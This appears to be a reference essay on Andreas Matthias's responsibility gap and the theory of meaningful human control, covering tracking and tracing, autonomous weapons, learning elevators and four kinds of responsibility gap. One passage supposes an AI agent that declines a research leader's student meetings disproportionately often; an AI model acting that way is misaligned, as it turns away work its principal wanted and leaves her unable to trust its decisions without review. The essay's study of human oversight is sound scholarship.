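# Meaningful human control as an answer to Andreas Matthias's responsibility gap

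## Matthias's argument that nobody is responsible for some machine actions

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm for which it would be unjust to hold any person responsible. Andreas Matthias, a philosopher and former programmer, introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004) to discuss machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. The gap has since become a standard topic in the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), where the usual examples are self-driving cars, medical software and autonomous weapons.

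Meaningful human control is one proposed answer to the responsibility gap. The phrase comes from the legal and political debate over autonomous weapons, where it meant that people should stay in control of decisions to use force, and so stay morally responsible for them. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) observed that policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant, and proposed one. Their theory describes how to design a system, and arrange the people around it, so that somebody remains responsible even when nobody is operating it directly. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divided the gap into four and proposed the same theory as an answer to all of them.

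### The argument

Matthias's reasoning takes three steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had suitable knowledge of it and control over it (the control condition).
2. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator has enough control over some actions of learning automata, his term for machines whose rules of behaviour change through their own operation.
3. It is therefore unjust to hold the manufacturer or the operator responsible for those actions.

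Getting from there to a gap takes one more assumption, which he leaves mostly unstated: that nobody else qualifies either.

Matthias calls a person responsible for an action if she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or if she is a fit target for reactions such as resentment, gratitude, censure and praise. Both senses require control "in a suitable sense", a phrase he takes from John Fischer and Martin Ravizza, whose theory of guidance control Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven later built on. To have this control, the person must know the particular facts surrounding the action, be able to decide freely, and have a suitable set of alternatives to choose from.

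Matthias says in a footnote that he will usually treat moral and legal responsibility, including liability, together. But his first premise, the control condition, is plausible for blame and punishment and does not describe much of the law of compensation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that strict liability and tort law require only fairly simple causal control, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A court could therefore order a manufacturer to pay for a machine's damage without contradicting anything Matthias shows about blame.

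### The operating manual

Matthias starts from the way people already divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does when it works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't. The operating manual defines this boundary by describing what the machine will do in normal operation, so a person who has read it can predict the machine's behavior and use it as she decides. The manual thus gives her control, and by putting the machine into operation she accepts the responsibility that comes with that control.

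The manual does not have to be written down. Everybody knows how to use a candle, so a man who burns down his house with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the common understanding of candles does not include explosions.

There are also accidents for which nobody is responsible. In Matthias's example, a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. A sandstorm hides the ground, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. The technician has too little control to be responsible, and nobody else is at fault. Society bears the loss, as it does with other accidents through taxes and insurance.

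This vehicle does not learn, so by Matthias's own account societies have long accepted some harms for which nobody is responsible. He therefore needs a reason why learning automata are worse. He argues mostly from scale, saying that society increasingly depends on such machines and that a growing class of harms for which nobody is responsible threatens both the consistency of moral practice and the foundation of liability law. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024), a survey of the debate, offers a sharper test. A gap exists only where people have a robust intuition that somebody should answer for the harm, but there is not enough responsibility to assign under the leading theories. Storm damage leaves no such gap, because all sides agree that looking for a culprit would be unreasonable.

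### The stranded executive

Adaptive elevators were already in regular use when Matthias wrote. They analyse the traffic in a building, typically with neural networks and trial-and-error learning, and adjust themselves to shorten waiting times. In his example, one leaves an important executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a business meeting, which causes considerable financial damage.

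The manufacturer's excuse is that the elevator had changed the parameters of its own program since delivery, to suit the building. The manufacturer could therefore no longer predict what it would do in a given situation, and could not have prevented the wait. A mathematical proof might show that the algorithm eventually converges on the lowest overall waiting time, but there could still be any number of bad waits before then. In a footnote, Matthias argues similarly that even if 97% of elevators operate within 1% of their best performance, this doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible. He dismisses statistics too quickly, because a manufacturer who knows the error rate knows that the elevator will strand somebody eventually, even without knowing whom or when.

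Matthias gives the programmer a defence in a version of the Mars case where the vehicle learns. The vehicle stores images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each crossing was, and avoids ground that looks difficult. If it still falls into a hole, the programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the fatal decision rested partly on experience the vehicle gathered after landing. The elevator's programmer could make the same argument about the elevator's experience of traffic in the building.

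Matthias does not discuss the operator, here the owner of the building, in the elevator passage, but his other remarks give reasons to excuse the owner. The owner gave no command that stranded anyone, just as the operator of the learning Mars vehicle gave no command that sent it into the hole. The manual could not list what the elevator would come to do, so the owner never received full control. The owner also could not have stood by to correct mistakes. Matthias gives the control system for 16 elevators in a 90-floor building as an example of a machine that is too fast, and has too many variables, for a human to control in real time.

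### From coder to creator of software organisms

Matthias describes the history of programming as a gradual loss of control to show that the elevator is not an unusual case. At first the programmer is a coder, who writes every statement the machine will execute. Anyone competent can inspect the program, every error is the programmer's, and responsibility is easy to assign. With expert systems, which draw conclusions from stored facts and rules, the programmer loses control over the order of execution, because a search procedure determines which rule applies next. Matthias considers this loss fairly harmless because people can still read and correct the facts and rules.

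A neural network stores what it has learned in a matrix of connection weights that the designer cannot read. The designer can find out what the network has learned only by feeding it test patterns and observing the output. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts to the results, also removes the distinction between training and use. In Matthias's office tower example, idle elevators should learn to wait on floor 34 during a week-long conference there, then change again when it ends. A system that can do this never finishes learning, so a test describes it only as it was on the day of the test. Because it learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable, and its creator has to permit them for the system to improve at all.

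In genetic programming, a simulated process of variation and selection writes the program. The designer of a neural network still sets its architecture, and the designer of a simpler genetic algorithm at least defines the symbols that make up a solution. Matthias argues that a programmer who uses genetic programming lacks even this minimal control. Autonomous agents, whether programs or robots, act out of their creator's sight, and the creator may learn of a fault too late to intervene. Control passes from the programmer partly to the machine and partly to the people and situations it encounters.

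These steps do not support the second premise equally. If a network has stopped changing, its maker can at least test it at length before selling it. It is learning during use that prevents prediction in the way the argument requires, while an agent's distance mainly affects whether someone can step in. Later writers have still applied the argument to much more than learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report that the worry about AI is now mainly about opacity, complexity and unpredictability. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to current AI agents because users, developers and deployers lack complete control over them. That is a weaker ground than Matthias's, since he asked for sufficient control, and people can be responsible for things they do not completely control, as dog owners are for their dogs.

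### What Matthias concedes, and what he refuses

Matthias thinks it is unrealistic to give up such machines. No program simple enough for a person to verify could handle planetary exploration, traffic control or automated diagnosis, and he thinks most citizens would not accept leaving such tasks undone. In his view, society therefore faces a gap that traditional concepts of responsibility cannot bridge.

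Matthias is less absolute in his footnotes, where he allows that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* elevators of this type if the manual did not properly warn of their dangers. He calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to choose. It is a different point only if responsibility has to be for the particular half-hour wait. Selling and installing an elevator are ordinary acts that people control.

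Another concession concerns a program that finds lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this produces more false alarms, which can cause a healthy patient great financial and emotional trouble. Matthias excuses the programmer for favoring the less dangerous kind of error, so long as the machine's limits are clear beforehand. He notes that society as a whole decides to use an inherently risky technology because it assumes that the benefits outweigh the risks. But a hospital decides to buy the program and an authority decides to approve it, and both can know the risk.

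Matthias argues that having a human expert verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it would defeat the program's purpose. The program is meant for places without an experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas, and if every machine could have its own expert, nobody would need the machine. This argument works for a remote clinic but not for a city hospital that has pathologists and wants to save their time. Matthias also claims more broadly that supervision is often impossible, either in principle or for economic reasons. The economic part of this claim is weak, because an owner who could pay for supervision and decides against it is responsible for that decision.

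Matthias ends the paper by calling for changes in moral practice and legislation, but he does not describe them. His dissertation, published as *Automaten als Träger von Rechten* (2008) ("automata as bearers of rights"), is subtitled as a plea for a change in the law.

By 2023 Matthias was more pessimistic. In an interview for The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*, he said that the gap was widening into a "responsibility abyss", with no accepted solution and more and more unpredictable AI in people's lives. The interviewer also raised the philosopher John Danaher's view that some gaps are welcome, because a machine could take over tragic choices, such as which Covid-19 patient gets a ventilator, and spare doctors the moral stain. Matthias thought this worse than rolling dice, which are at least random. He said that an AI system's decisions rest on an American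 or Chinese ideological foundation and only look impartial because the system is obscure.

He also told the newspaper that AI "is not our main problem", and pointed to Apple's €13 billion tax dispute and to the makers of "forever chemicals". His objection in these cases is that nobody holds people at the companies accountable for conduct they control, whereas his 2004 argument concerned harms over which nobody had enough control.

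### Which premise the replies deny

Some critics reject the control condition. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, denies that a person must control a course of events once it is under way to be responsible for its outcome. Its example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver controls nothing during the seizure but is still responsible, because they knew the risk and chose to drive. The same reasoning applies to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and to the occupant of a self-driving car. The chapter accepts that a gap may remain where nobody could foresee the harm. A defender of the control condition can also answer that the driver had control when getting into the car.

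In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener drops the condition for only one form of responsibility. A lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck is not to blame, but Kiener thinks he still owes the parents an answer, because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have an obligation to guard against. Many people are in the same position after an accident with an autonomous vehicle, so Kiener sees an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap. This doesn't challenge the first premise as it applies to blame, but it does count against Matthias on his own terms, since he named the ability to explain oneself as one of the two things responsibility means.

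Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, dispute the second premise. They keep the control condition but argue that critics overlook indirect control. A drunk person may lack direct control over what he does, but he can still be to blame because he could have prevented it while sober. If there was no such earlier failure, the harm was an accident and there is no responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that engineers and institutions can make the second premise false, because how much control anyone has over an autonomous system depends on its design and on what its users understand.

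Other writers do not contest the argument but disagree about how to respond to it. Danaher would leave some gaps open. Da Silva reports that Robert Sparrow called for a ban on autonomous weapons, partly to avoid gaps. Sparrow thus proposed for one class of machine what Matthias thought unrealistic for all of them. Others want the law to make somebody liable once the harm has happened.

That last proposal differs from preventing a gap by design, which means arranging matters before the machine runs so that some person has the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. Assigning responsibility afterwards means finding someone to pay, explain or apologise. An insurer can compensate the stranded executive without anyone becoming responsible for his wait. Da Silva argues more generally that holding a person liable who is not in fact responsible does not close the moral gap. He also reports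 a dilemma that Kiener raised about commanders and chief executives who accept responsibility because of their role. If they were already blameworthy, there was no gap, and if they were not, accepting the role's burdens does not make them blameworthy.

Prevention can aim to make bad outcomes rarer or to ensure that somebody is responsible for them. A rule that sends an elevator to anyone who has waited five minutes would make long waits rarer, without making anybody responsible for those that still occur. A building manager who understands how the elevator behaves and can switch off its learning could be responsible for long waits, even if their number stayed the same. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks emphasize reducing risk. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for both systems that avoid unreasonable risks and a person to turn to when something goes wrong.

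## Tracking and tracing: the two conditions of meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" came into wide use through *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British campaign group Article 36. A minister had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control, while the Ministry of Defence had written that an unmanned aircraft could legally fire based on its own sensors, provided that its control system properly assessed the legal principles. Article 36 pointed out that requiring "human control" alone rules out very little, since somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission. It asked for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks. This would require the people planning an attack to have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects, a human operator to start the attack by a positive action,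 and those involved to be accountable for the outcome.

In 2014 UNIDIR, the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, noted that people were leaving "over individual attacks" off the phrase "meaningful human control", so it was unclear whether humans were meant to control the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the more basic problem was the lack of an account of what kind of control makes a person responsible.

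Keeping a human "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful human control. Someone whose only task is to press a button when a light goes on is in the loop, but has neither the information nor the options to influence what happens. Another person may control one part of the process but not the morally important part. Even someone whose decision affects the outcome may lack the relevant control if she misjudges what the machine can do or cannot respond properly under the circumstances.

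### Guidance control, with the machine included

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their idea of control from compatibilism, the view in the philosophy of free will that people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. Compatibilists assess responsibility by looking at the quality of the process that leads to an action. This matters for machines because, if responsibility required a special human power to escape causation, handing a decision to a machine would automatically end responsibility.

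In the theory of John Fischer and Martin Ravizza (1998), a person is responsible for an action if she has guidance control over it. Guidance control has two parts. The first is that the process behind the action must be moderately responsive to reasons. This means that in many circumstances it leads her to recognise the reasons that bear on the action, and in at least some of them she acts accordingly. An agoraphobic fails this test if she sees that somebody in the street needs help and agrees that she ought to go out, but cannot do it.

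The decision-making process must also be the person's own. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's. To make the process her own, a person must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her morally for those effects, and she must base both beliefs on evidence. Somebody who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this requirement. She cannot predict how the coin will land, but she knows that she chose a random procedure and that she is still responsible for the result.

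Matthias also drew his notion of control from Fischer and Ravizza's theory, but he requires more than they do. He requires that the person have alternatives to choose from, whereas they consider how the process behind an action would respond in other circumstances, whether or not the person could bring those circumstances about. A theory of this kind can more easily cover an operator who could not have intervened at the critical moment.

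Fischer and Ravizza mainly consider processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on philosophers and cognitive scientists who think the mind extends into tools and surroundings, and they count the autonomous machine as part of the process by which people act. They apply both parts of guidance control to the whole socio-technical system, which includes the machine and the people, organisations and rules through which it works. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership the tracing condition.

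This step works without the bold claim about minds, as long as people pursue their purposes through the machine. The difficulty is that hundreds of people may have contributed to a weapon or a car, whereas a mind belongs to one person.

### Tracking

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain it with a tennis match. A viewer watches Federer closing in on victory over Nadal in the Wimbledon final, fetches a coffee, returns to see Federer serving for the match, and switches off, sure that he has won. In fact rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. Play later resumes and Federer does win. The viewer's belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but she does not know that he won, because she would have believed it even if he had lost. Nozick therefore adds two conditionals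 to true belief:

- If it were not so, the person would not believe it.
- If it were so, the person would believe it.

An instrument can do the tracking instead of a person. A sensor tracks the presence of children at a target if it would indicate children when they were there and would not when they were absent.

Meaningful human control requires a system to track both the relevant facts and the relevant moral reasons of human beings. If the figures at the target are young men carrying explosives and not children, the commander's reasons may change, and the system's behaviour should change with them. Suppose the owner of the elevator that stranded the executive decides that nobody should wait more than ten minutes, even if the average wait gets longer. If the elevator keeps minimising the average wait, it tracks the traffic but not the owner's reasons.

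Whether a system tracks something also depends on the people using it. A fuel gauge that always reads 10% too high tracks the fuel level for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a new crew that doesn't.

A system can give correct answers without tracking anything relevant, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show with a program that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They describe the program as classifying new photos without fail, but the original made mistakes and was flawed by design. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained it on 20 photos, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and ten students trusted it to work well in the real world. After the students saw explanations of the individual predictions, only three trusted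 it, and the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

Invented counts make the idealised version clearer. Suppose the program answers "wolf" whenever it detects snow, and somebody tests it on two sets of 200 and 100 photos:

| Invented photo set | Wolves in snow | Wolves on grass | Huskies in snow | Huskies on grass | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 of 200 |
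| New photos | 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 70 of 100 |

The program scores 100% on the original test, yet it violates both conditionals. It would still have answered "wolf" if one of the snowy animals had been a husky, and it would have answered "husky" if one of the wolves had stood on grass. The original test missed this because it contained neither case. Adding a single photo of a husky in the snow would have exposed the problem, but adding more photos of the same kind would not.

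A machine can score well without responding to the right thing. This is a better reason for distrusting good statistics than the one Matthias gave, that they do not rule out errors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count a probabilistic system as tracking if it responds reliably enough for the purpose, even if it sometimes makes errors.

They also require that the responsiveness be demonstrable and verifiable, which is hard with machine learning. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives the example of a network that sorts medical images into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information left in them by mistake. People often cannot express the cue such a network uses in concepts they understand, so they struggle to anticipate the error. A hospital could get excellent results when testing such a program and still be unable to show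 that the program tracks cancer.

The required degree of responsiveness remains an open question. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a reasonable threshold that varies with the setting, so that a care robot must respond more to a user's distress than a shop robot must. Ratti finds it unclear whether their account allows for degrees of control, and adopts a continuum of control for scientific work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's talk of "enhancing" control suggests they would accept degrees, but a court or regulator would still need to know where the threshold lies.

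### Tracing

Philosophers trace a drunk driver's responsibility for an accident back to her earlier choice to drink when she knew she would drive. If somebody had secretly drugged her tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases with many people and a partly autonomous machine. Modern airliners carry collision avoidance systems, which pilots can override but normally defer to in a split-second emergency. A pilot therefore has a duty to check before the flight, or have others check, whether the system will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects this duty and later cannot avoid a collision, his responsibility traces back to the missed check.

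The pilot cannot inspect everything himself, so he relies on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If one of them failed, responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers must not make the pilot's checks impossible or unduly difficult.

The tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who meets both of these requirements:

1. The person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
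2. The same person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of those effects and their own role.

At least one person must meet both requirements, but it is easy for different people to meet one each. Suppose that the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume that commanders will take the important decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they overrate the weapon because they have had too little training. The organisation's members have all the necessary knowledge between them, and everyone may be acting in good faith. Yet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap, since no single person meets both requirements.

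A commander who skipped the training on offer was still "in a position to understand" the weapon, so her ignorance is no excuse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are less careful when they add that a system may escape meaningful human control if commanders do not *perceive* its actions as their own. Taken literally, this would let a commander avoid responsibility by not caring. But they attribute the missing sense of ownership to insufficient training and experience, so the sensible reading is that the armed forces must put commanders in a position to recognise their responsibility, and that a commander who then disregards it is still responsible.

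### Control at a distance

Both conditions allow the responsible person to be far from the machine and to have acted long before it does. This matters in a dispute about weapons, where Peter Asaro holds that a human operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda replies that no operator needs to take part then if commanders have followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's. They will then use the weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and if they use it elsewhere, the harm traces back to their culpable decision.

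Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control need not be close in time or space. They doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a procedure can require a commander to understand a weapon without making her able to do so. The former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon lists what a general would have to assess before deployment, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could take it over, and whether staff could switch it off immediately. On tracking, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven side with the critics. In 2018 they judged that a weapon that starts attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control.

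Their account thus keeps Article 36's demands for information and accountability but drops the demand that a human being initiate every attack. Campaigners may see that as a loss. It is defensible if the purpose is to keep someone responsible, because the operator who presses a button when the light goes on takes the positive action Article 36 demanded but may be the wrong person to blame.

The account also allows a person to have meaningful human control while acting wrongly. A commander might know that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict and use it anyway for military advantage. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, this attack satisfies both conditions. The weapon responds to her wrong reasons and to the features of the battlefield that she cares about, and she understands the weapon and her own position. She is plainly culpable, so a theory of responsibility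 should give this result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing as necessary conditions of meaningful human control, and do not claim that a system that meets them will behave well.

### Whose reasons, and which kind

The definition of tracking does not specify whose reasons count, except that they must be human. They may be those of operators, designers, legislators or others, depending on the case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a self-driving car should follow society's traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not an individual driver's peculiar interpretation of them. They accept that two people who agree on how a car behaves could disagree on whether it is under meaningful human control, because they disagree about which norms it should follow. This makes the condition hard to use as a neutral test. Later work tries to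 place the possible reasons on a scale from near to distant.

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, identifies a further ambiguity, between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. Other writers on meaningful human control had described tracking in terms of intentions and plans, which are at best close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this cannot be right if the account rests on Fischer and Ravizza. A drug addict acts on a motivating reason every time she takes the drug, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to the normative reasons for stopping.

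The unlawful commander now looks like a problem, because her weapon responds to her motives and not to the reasons she ought to have followed. The best reply is to judge the commander and the weapon together. Guidance control requires that a process *can* respond to strong reasons, not that it always does, since otherwise nobody could be responsible for doing wrong. The commander could have treated the law as a reason to hold back, and then she would not have launched the weapon. But this reply covers only the launch. Once launched, a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants does not respond to the normative reasons for sparing civilians, whatever its commander would have wanted.

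Veluwenkamp then raises a difficulty for the normative reading. Some reasons belong to a particular person, such as a reason to visit a woman because she is *my* mother. Others are agent-neutral, meaning they are reasons for anybody. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If a car should brake because braking prevents harm, the designer has that reason as much as the driver does, so the car's tracking it does not show which of them is responsible. Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses: deny that reasons are agent-neutral, return to motivating reasons and lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza, or let tracing alone determine who is responsible. He prefers the last.

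Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, defend a place for tracking. They argue that the reasons a system should track attach to people through their roles. For example, a research leader who lets an AI agent handle her correspondence is bound by her institution's confidentiality rule because she is a member, and has a duty to mentor students because she is their supervisor. An agent that tracks these reasons tracks her reasons, even if the rules ultimately rest on considerations that hold for everyone. They concede that their account therefore applies only where somebody occupies such a role.

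Their reply works well for one person and her assistant, but less well for a cancer program, where the programmer, the hospital and the doctor all have role-based reasons to avoid a missed tumour. Veluwenkamp's preferred solution is simpler and requires little change to the 2018 account, because the passages he quotes to show that tracking assigns responsibility come from other papers, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already rely on tracing to find the responsible person.

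### The deployment and the learned action

If tracing alone has to close the responsibility gap, it matters who can meet the tracing condition. The condition requires someone who understands the system's *possible* effects, but that person need not foresee the actual one. A building manager who knows that the elevator will occasionally strand somebody can therefore meet it. Matthias could answer that she is responsible only for running the elevator, not for what it learned to do to the executive.

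A drunk driver cannot foresee which street she will be on or whom she will hit, but she is responsible for the injury as well as the drinking, because she knowingly risked that kind of harm. Someone who tosses a coin is likewise responsible for the result, though she could not predict it. In the same way, responsibility can extend to an action a machine has learned when it falls within a range of effects that somebody understood.

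Tracing cannot extend to an effect that nobody was in a position to expect. Suppose an elevator learns to skip floors where wheelchair users take longer to board, and nobody could have expected it. Tracing then leads only to the decision to install the elevator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would have to say that the elevator was not under meaningful human control. That conclusion gives designers a reason to limit what an elevator can learn, but it doesn't identify anyone responsible for what happened to the wheelchair users.

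Continued learning also makes a person's earlier understanding of a system outdated, so the duty to check it recurs. Baum and colleagues describe how the research leader's agent might have a sound reason for declining each meeting, yet turn down her students' requests disproportionately often. She can discover this only by reviewing many decisions. If she sees the pattern and leaves the agent's instructions unchanged, later refusals trace back to her.

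Unlike the drunk driver, who had already done wrong before the accident, a manager who chooses a good elevator, learns its error rate and warns the tenants is not at fault. Tracing leads to someone who understood and accepted the risk but does not deserve blame. For such cases, Baum and colleagues propose strict moral answerability, a duty to answer for the harm regardless of fault, because the person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. The executive could then demand an explanation from the manager but would still have nobody to resent.

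## Four responsibility gaps and what the account offers for each

A person can owe an explanation without deserving blame, as the building manager may, so one kind of responsibility can be missing while another remains. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds: culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. They argue that AI can open a gap in each, and that Matthias addressed only the gap in culpability. The second claim is slightly unfair to Matthias, who also counted the ability to explain one's intentions as responsibility, but he never considered how that ability might fail separately.

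### Culpability and the problem of many hands

A person is culpable when they can justifiably be blamed for wrongdoing on the basis of their intention, knowledge or control. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a self-driving car crash that was avoidable, although no individual could have predicted or prevented it. The driver shares control with an automated system. One company builds the car, others supply its software and learning components, and some of the data come from other drivers. Public agencies set standards for the car, regulate traffic and license the driver. Anyone involved may act wrongly and still have a legitimate excuse, because they could not foresee what the whole arrangement would do.

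People who can escape blame in this way have less incentive to make the system safe. Victims are less likely to be compensated. They also have nobody they can fairly be angry with, which may tempt them to look for a scapegoat.

Organisations produced such gaps long before machines could learn. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard or impossible to blame any of them for it. For example, a benefits office might wrongly stop a family's payments because one clerk miscopied a date, a second relied on the file, and a third correctly applied the rule to the wrong date. None of them did anything bad enough to deserve blame for the family's hardship. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that AI makes this problem worse by adding unpredictability and opacity. If so, replacing a learning system with a simpler program would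 not be enough to close the gap, because the work around it would still be divided among many people.

### Accountability and active responsibility

Moral accountability is people's duty to explain their reasons and actions to one another. It covers serious matters as well as everyday ones, such as why someone was late or turned down a job. In the 2021 paper's example, a doctor uses a deep-learning program and cannot explain her diagnosis to the patient, because even the program's designers largely do not know how it distinguishes positive cases from negative ones. Companies add to the problem by keeping their systems secret from competitors and users. Losing such explanations matters because they build trust, and because people who expect questions think harder about how their actions affect others.

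The doctor may not know why the program flagged an image, but she can still explain why she relied on it, how often it is wrong and what else she checked. These are *her* reasons, and moral accountability is about a person's reasons. But a patient who wants to know what in the image indicates cancer will get no answer.

Public accountability is the duty of public agents to explain and justify their conduct to a public forum, which can question them, judge them and sometimes impose consequences. Officials who dealt with citizens in person used to have considerable discretion. Digital systems have moved much of it to the programmers who turn legislation into software and the analysts who manage the data. Many of these people work for private companies that are not accountable to voters. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors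 who could not or would not explain the errors of systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. Without public accountability, citizens lose a check on the abuse of power, and agencies lose a way of learning from their mistakes. A confidential contract can create this gap even when the algorithm is not opaque.

Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to promote shared goals and prevent harm. A manager at an IT company may not recognise this duty because she sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that limiting their effects on privacy is not her job. Soldiers with a new AI weapon may know that they must use it lawfully, but lack the training to do so or the strength to resist pressure from their superiors.

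"Gap" here means that the manager has a duty but fails to see it, whereas a culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame. If she should have recognized her duty, her failure makes her culpable for the harm that follows.

### What tracking and tracing contribute

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would apply tracking by listing everyone whose reasons a system reflects or should reflect, and tracing by checking whether these people have the capacities their roles require.

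| Gap | Contribution of tracking | Contribution of tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Blame can extend to companies and regulators whose plans shaped the system | Blame goes to people who had a fair chance to avoid the harm, so drivers do not become scapegoats |
| Moral accountability | More people owe an explanation than the user alone | Users such as doctors must understand the system and their own part in the decision |
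| Public accountability | Authorities and companies must explain their political and strategic choices | Public officials, and not only contractors, must be able and willing to explain decisions |
| Active responsibility | Designers and policy-makers see which values conflict and what they must design for | People get the knowledge, opportunity and motivation to do their duty |

Most of these contributions are requirements, and a rule that officials must be able to explain an automated decision, for instance, does not give them that ability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci present the proposal as a sketch and leave how far it closes the gaps to later work.

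### Fatalism and deflationism

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute to Matthias and Sparrow the view that the responsibility gap is new and intractable, which they call "fatalism". They answer that the gap is partly old and that better design can address it. But they concede in a footnote that meaningful human control may be impossible for learning systems that can reprogram themselves, because nobody could demonstrate that such systems track the right reasons. Their account gives people a reason not to use these systems. Matthias had already posed this choice between using learning machines and preserving responsibility.

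Deflationists think that the gap is neither new nor a problem. Some argue that if machines reduce the number of deaths, society should accept that nobody is responsible for the deaths that remain. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this ignores individual rights and the fair distribution of risk. They consider more carefully *Just War and Robots' Killings*, in which Simpson and Müller (2015) try to respect both.

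Simpson and Müller answer Sparrow, who argued that neither the designer, the commander nor the machine can be responsible when an autonomous weapon kills unjustly. They first deny that a machine's near-autonomy excuses the people who deploy it. A warlord who arms children is responsible for the killings that follow, even though the children partly decide for themselves.

They then compare weapons with other engineered products. An engineer must build a bridge to a required degree of reliability, called its tolerance level. An official must inspect it, and drivers must respect its weight limit. If the bridge collapses under conditions it should have withstood, at least one of these people is responsible. But suppose a once-in-300-years flood destroys the bridge and kills people. Building it to withstand such a flood would have used money that could do more good elsewhere, so nobody is to blame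 for the deaths.

A single failure does not always show that a product is below standard. If the standard for an anti-malarial drug allows hallucinations in at most one patient in 1,000, one hallucinating patient does not show that the drug fails it. The company may owe the patient compensation, and is responsible in that sense, but it is not blameworthy. Simpson and Müller think the same can hold for simple autonomous machines such as automated elevators. By their reasoning, nobody would be to blame for the stranded executive's wait if the elevator met its required standard.

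Weapons raise a further problem, because enemy civilians never agreed to the risk and robots seem to protect one side's soldiers at the civilians' expense. Simpson and Müller approach this through policies for a population of 20 million, two of which they take from the philosopher James Lenman:

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 in 500,000 for everybody | 40 |
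| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everybody | 20 |
| Endangering a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million people | 10 |
| Larger equal reduction | 1 in 2 million for everybody | 10 |

Endangering a minority causes fewer deaths than the equal reduction, but it is objectionable because it makes a million people less safe to benefit the others. Simpson and Müller argue that armed robots can be like the unequal reduction. The soldiers replaced by robots face no risk, and civilians are safer too if robots kill fewer of them than human soldiers would. The larger equal reduction would be fairer, but this technology cannot provide it.

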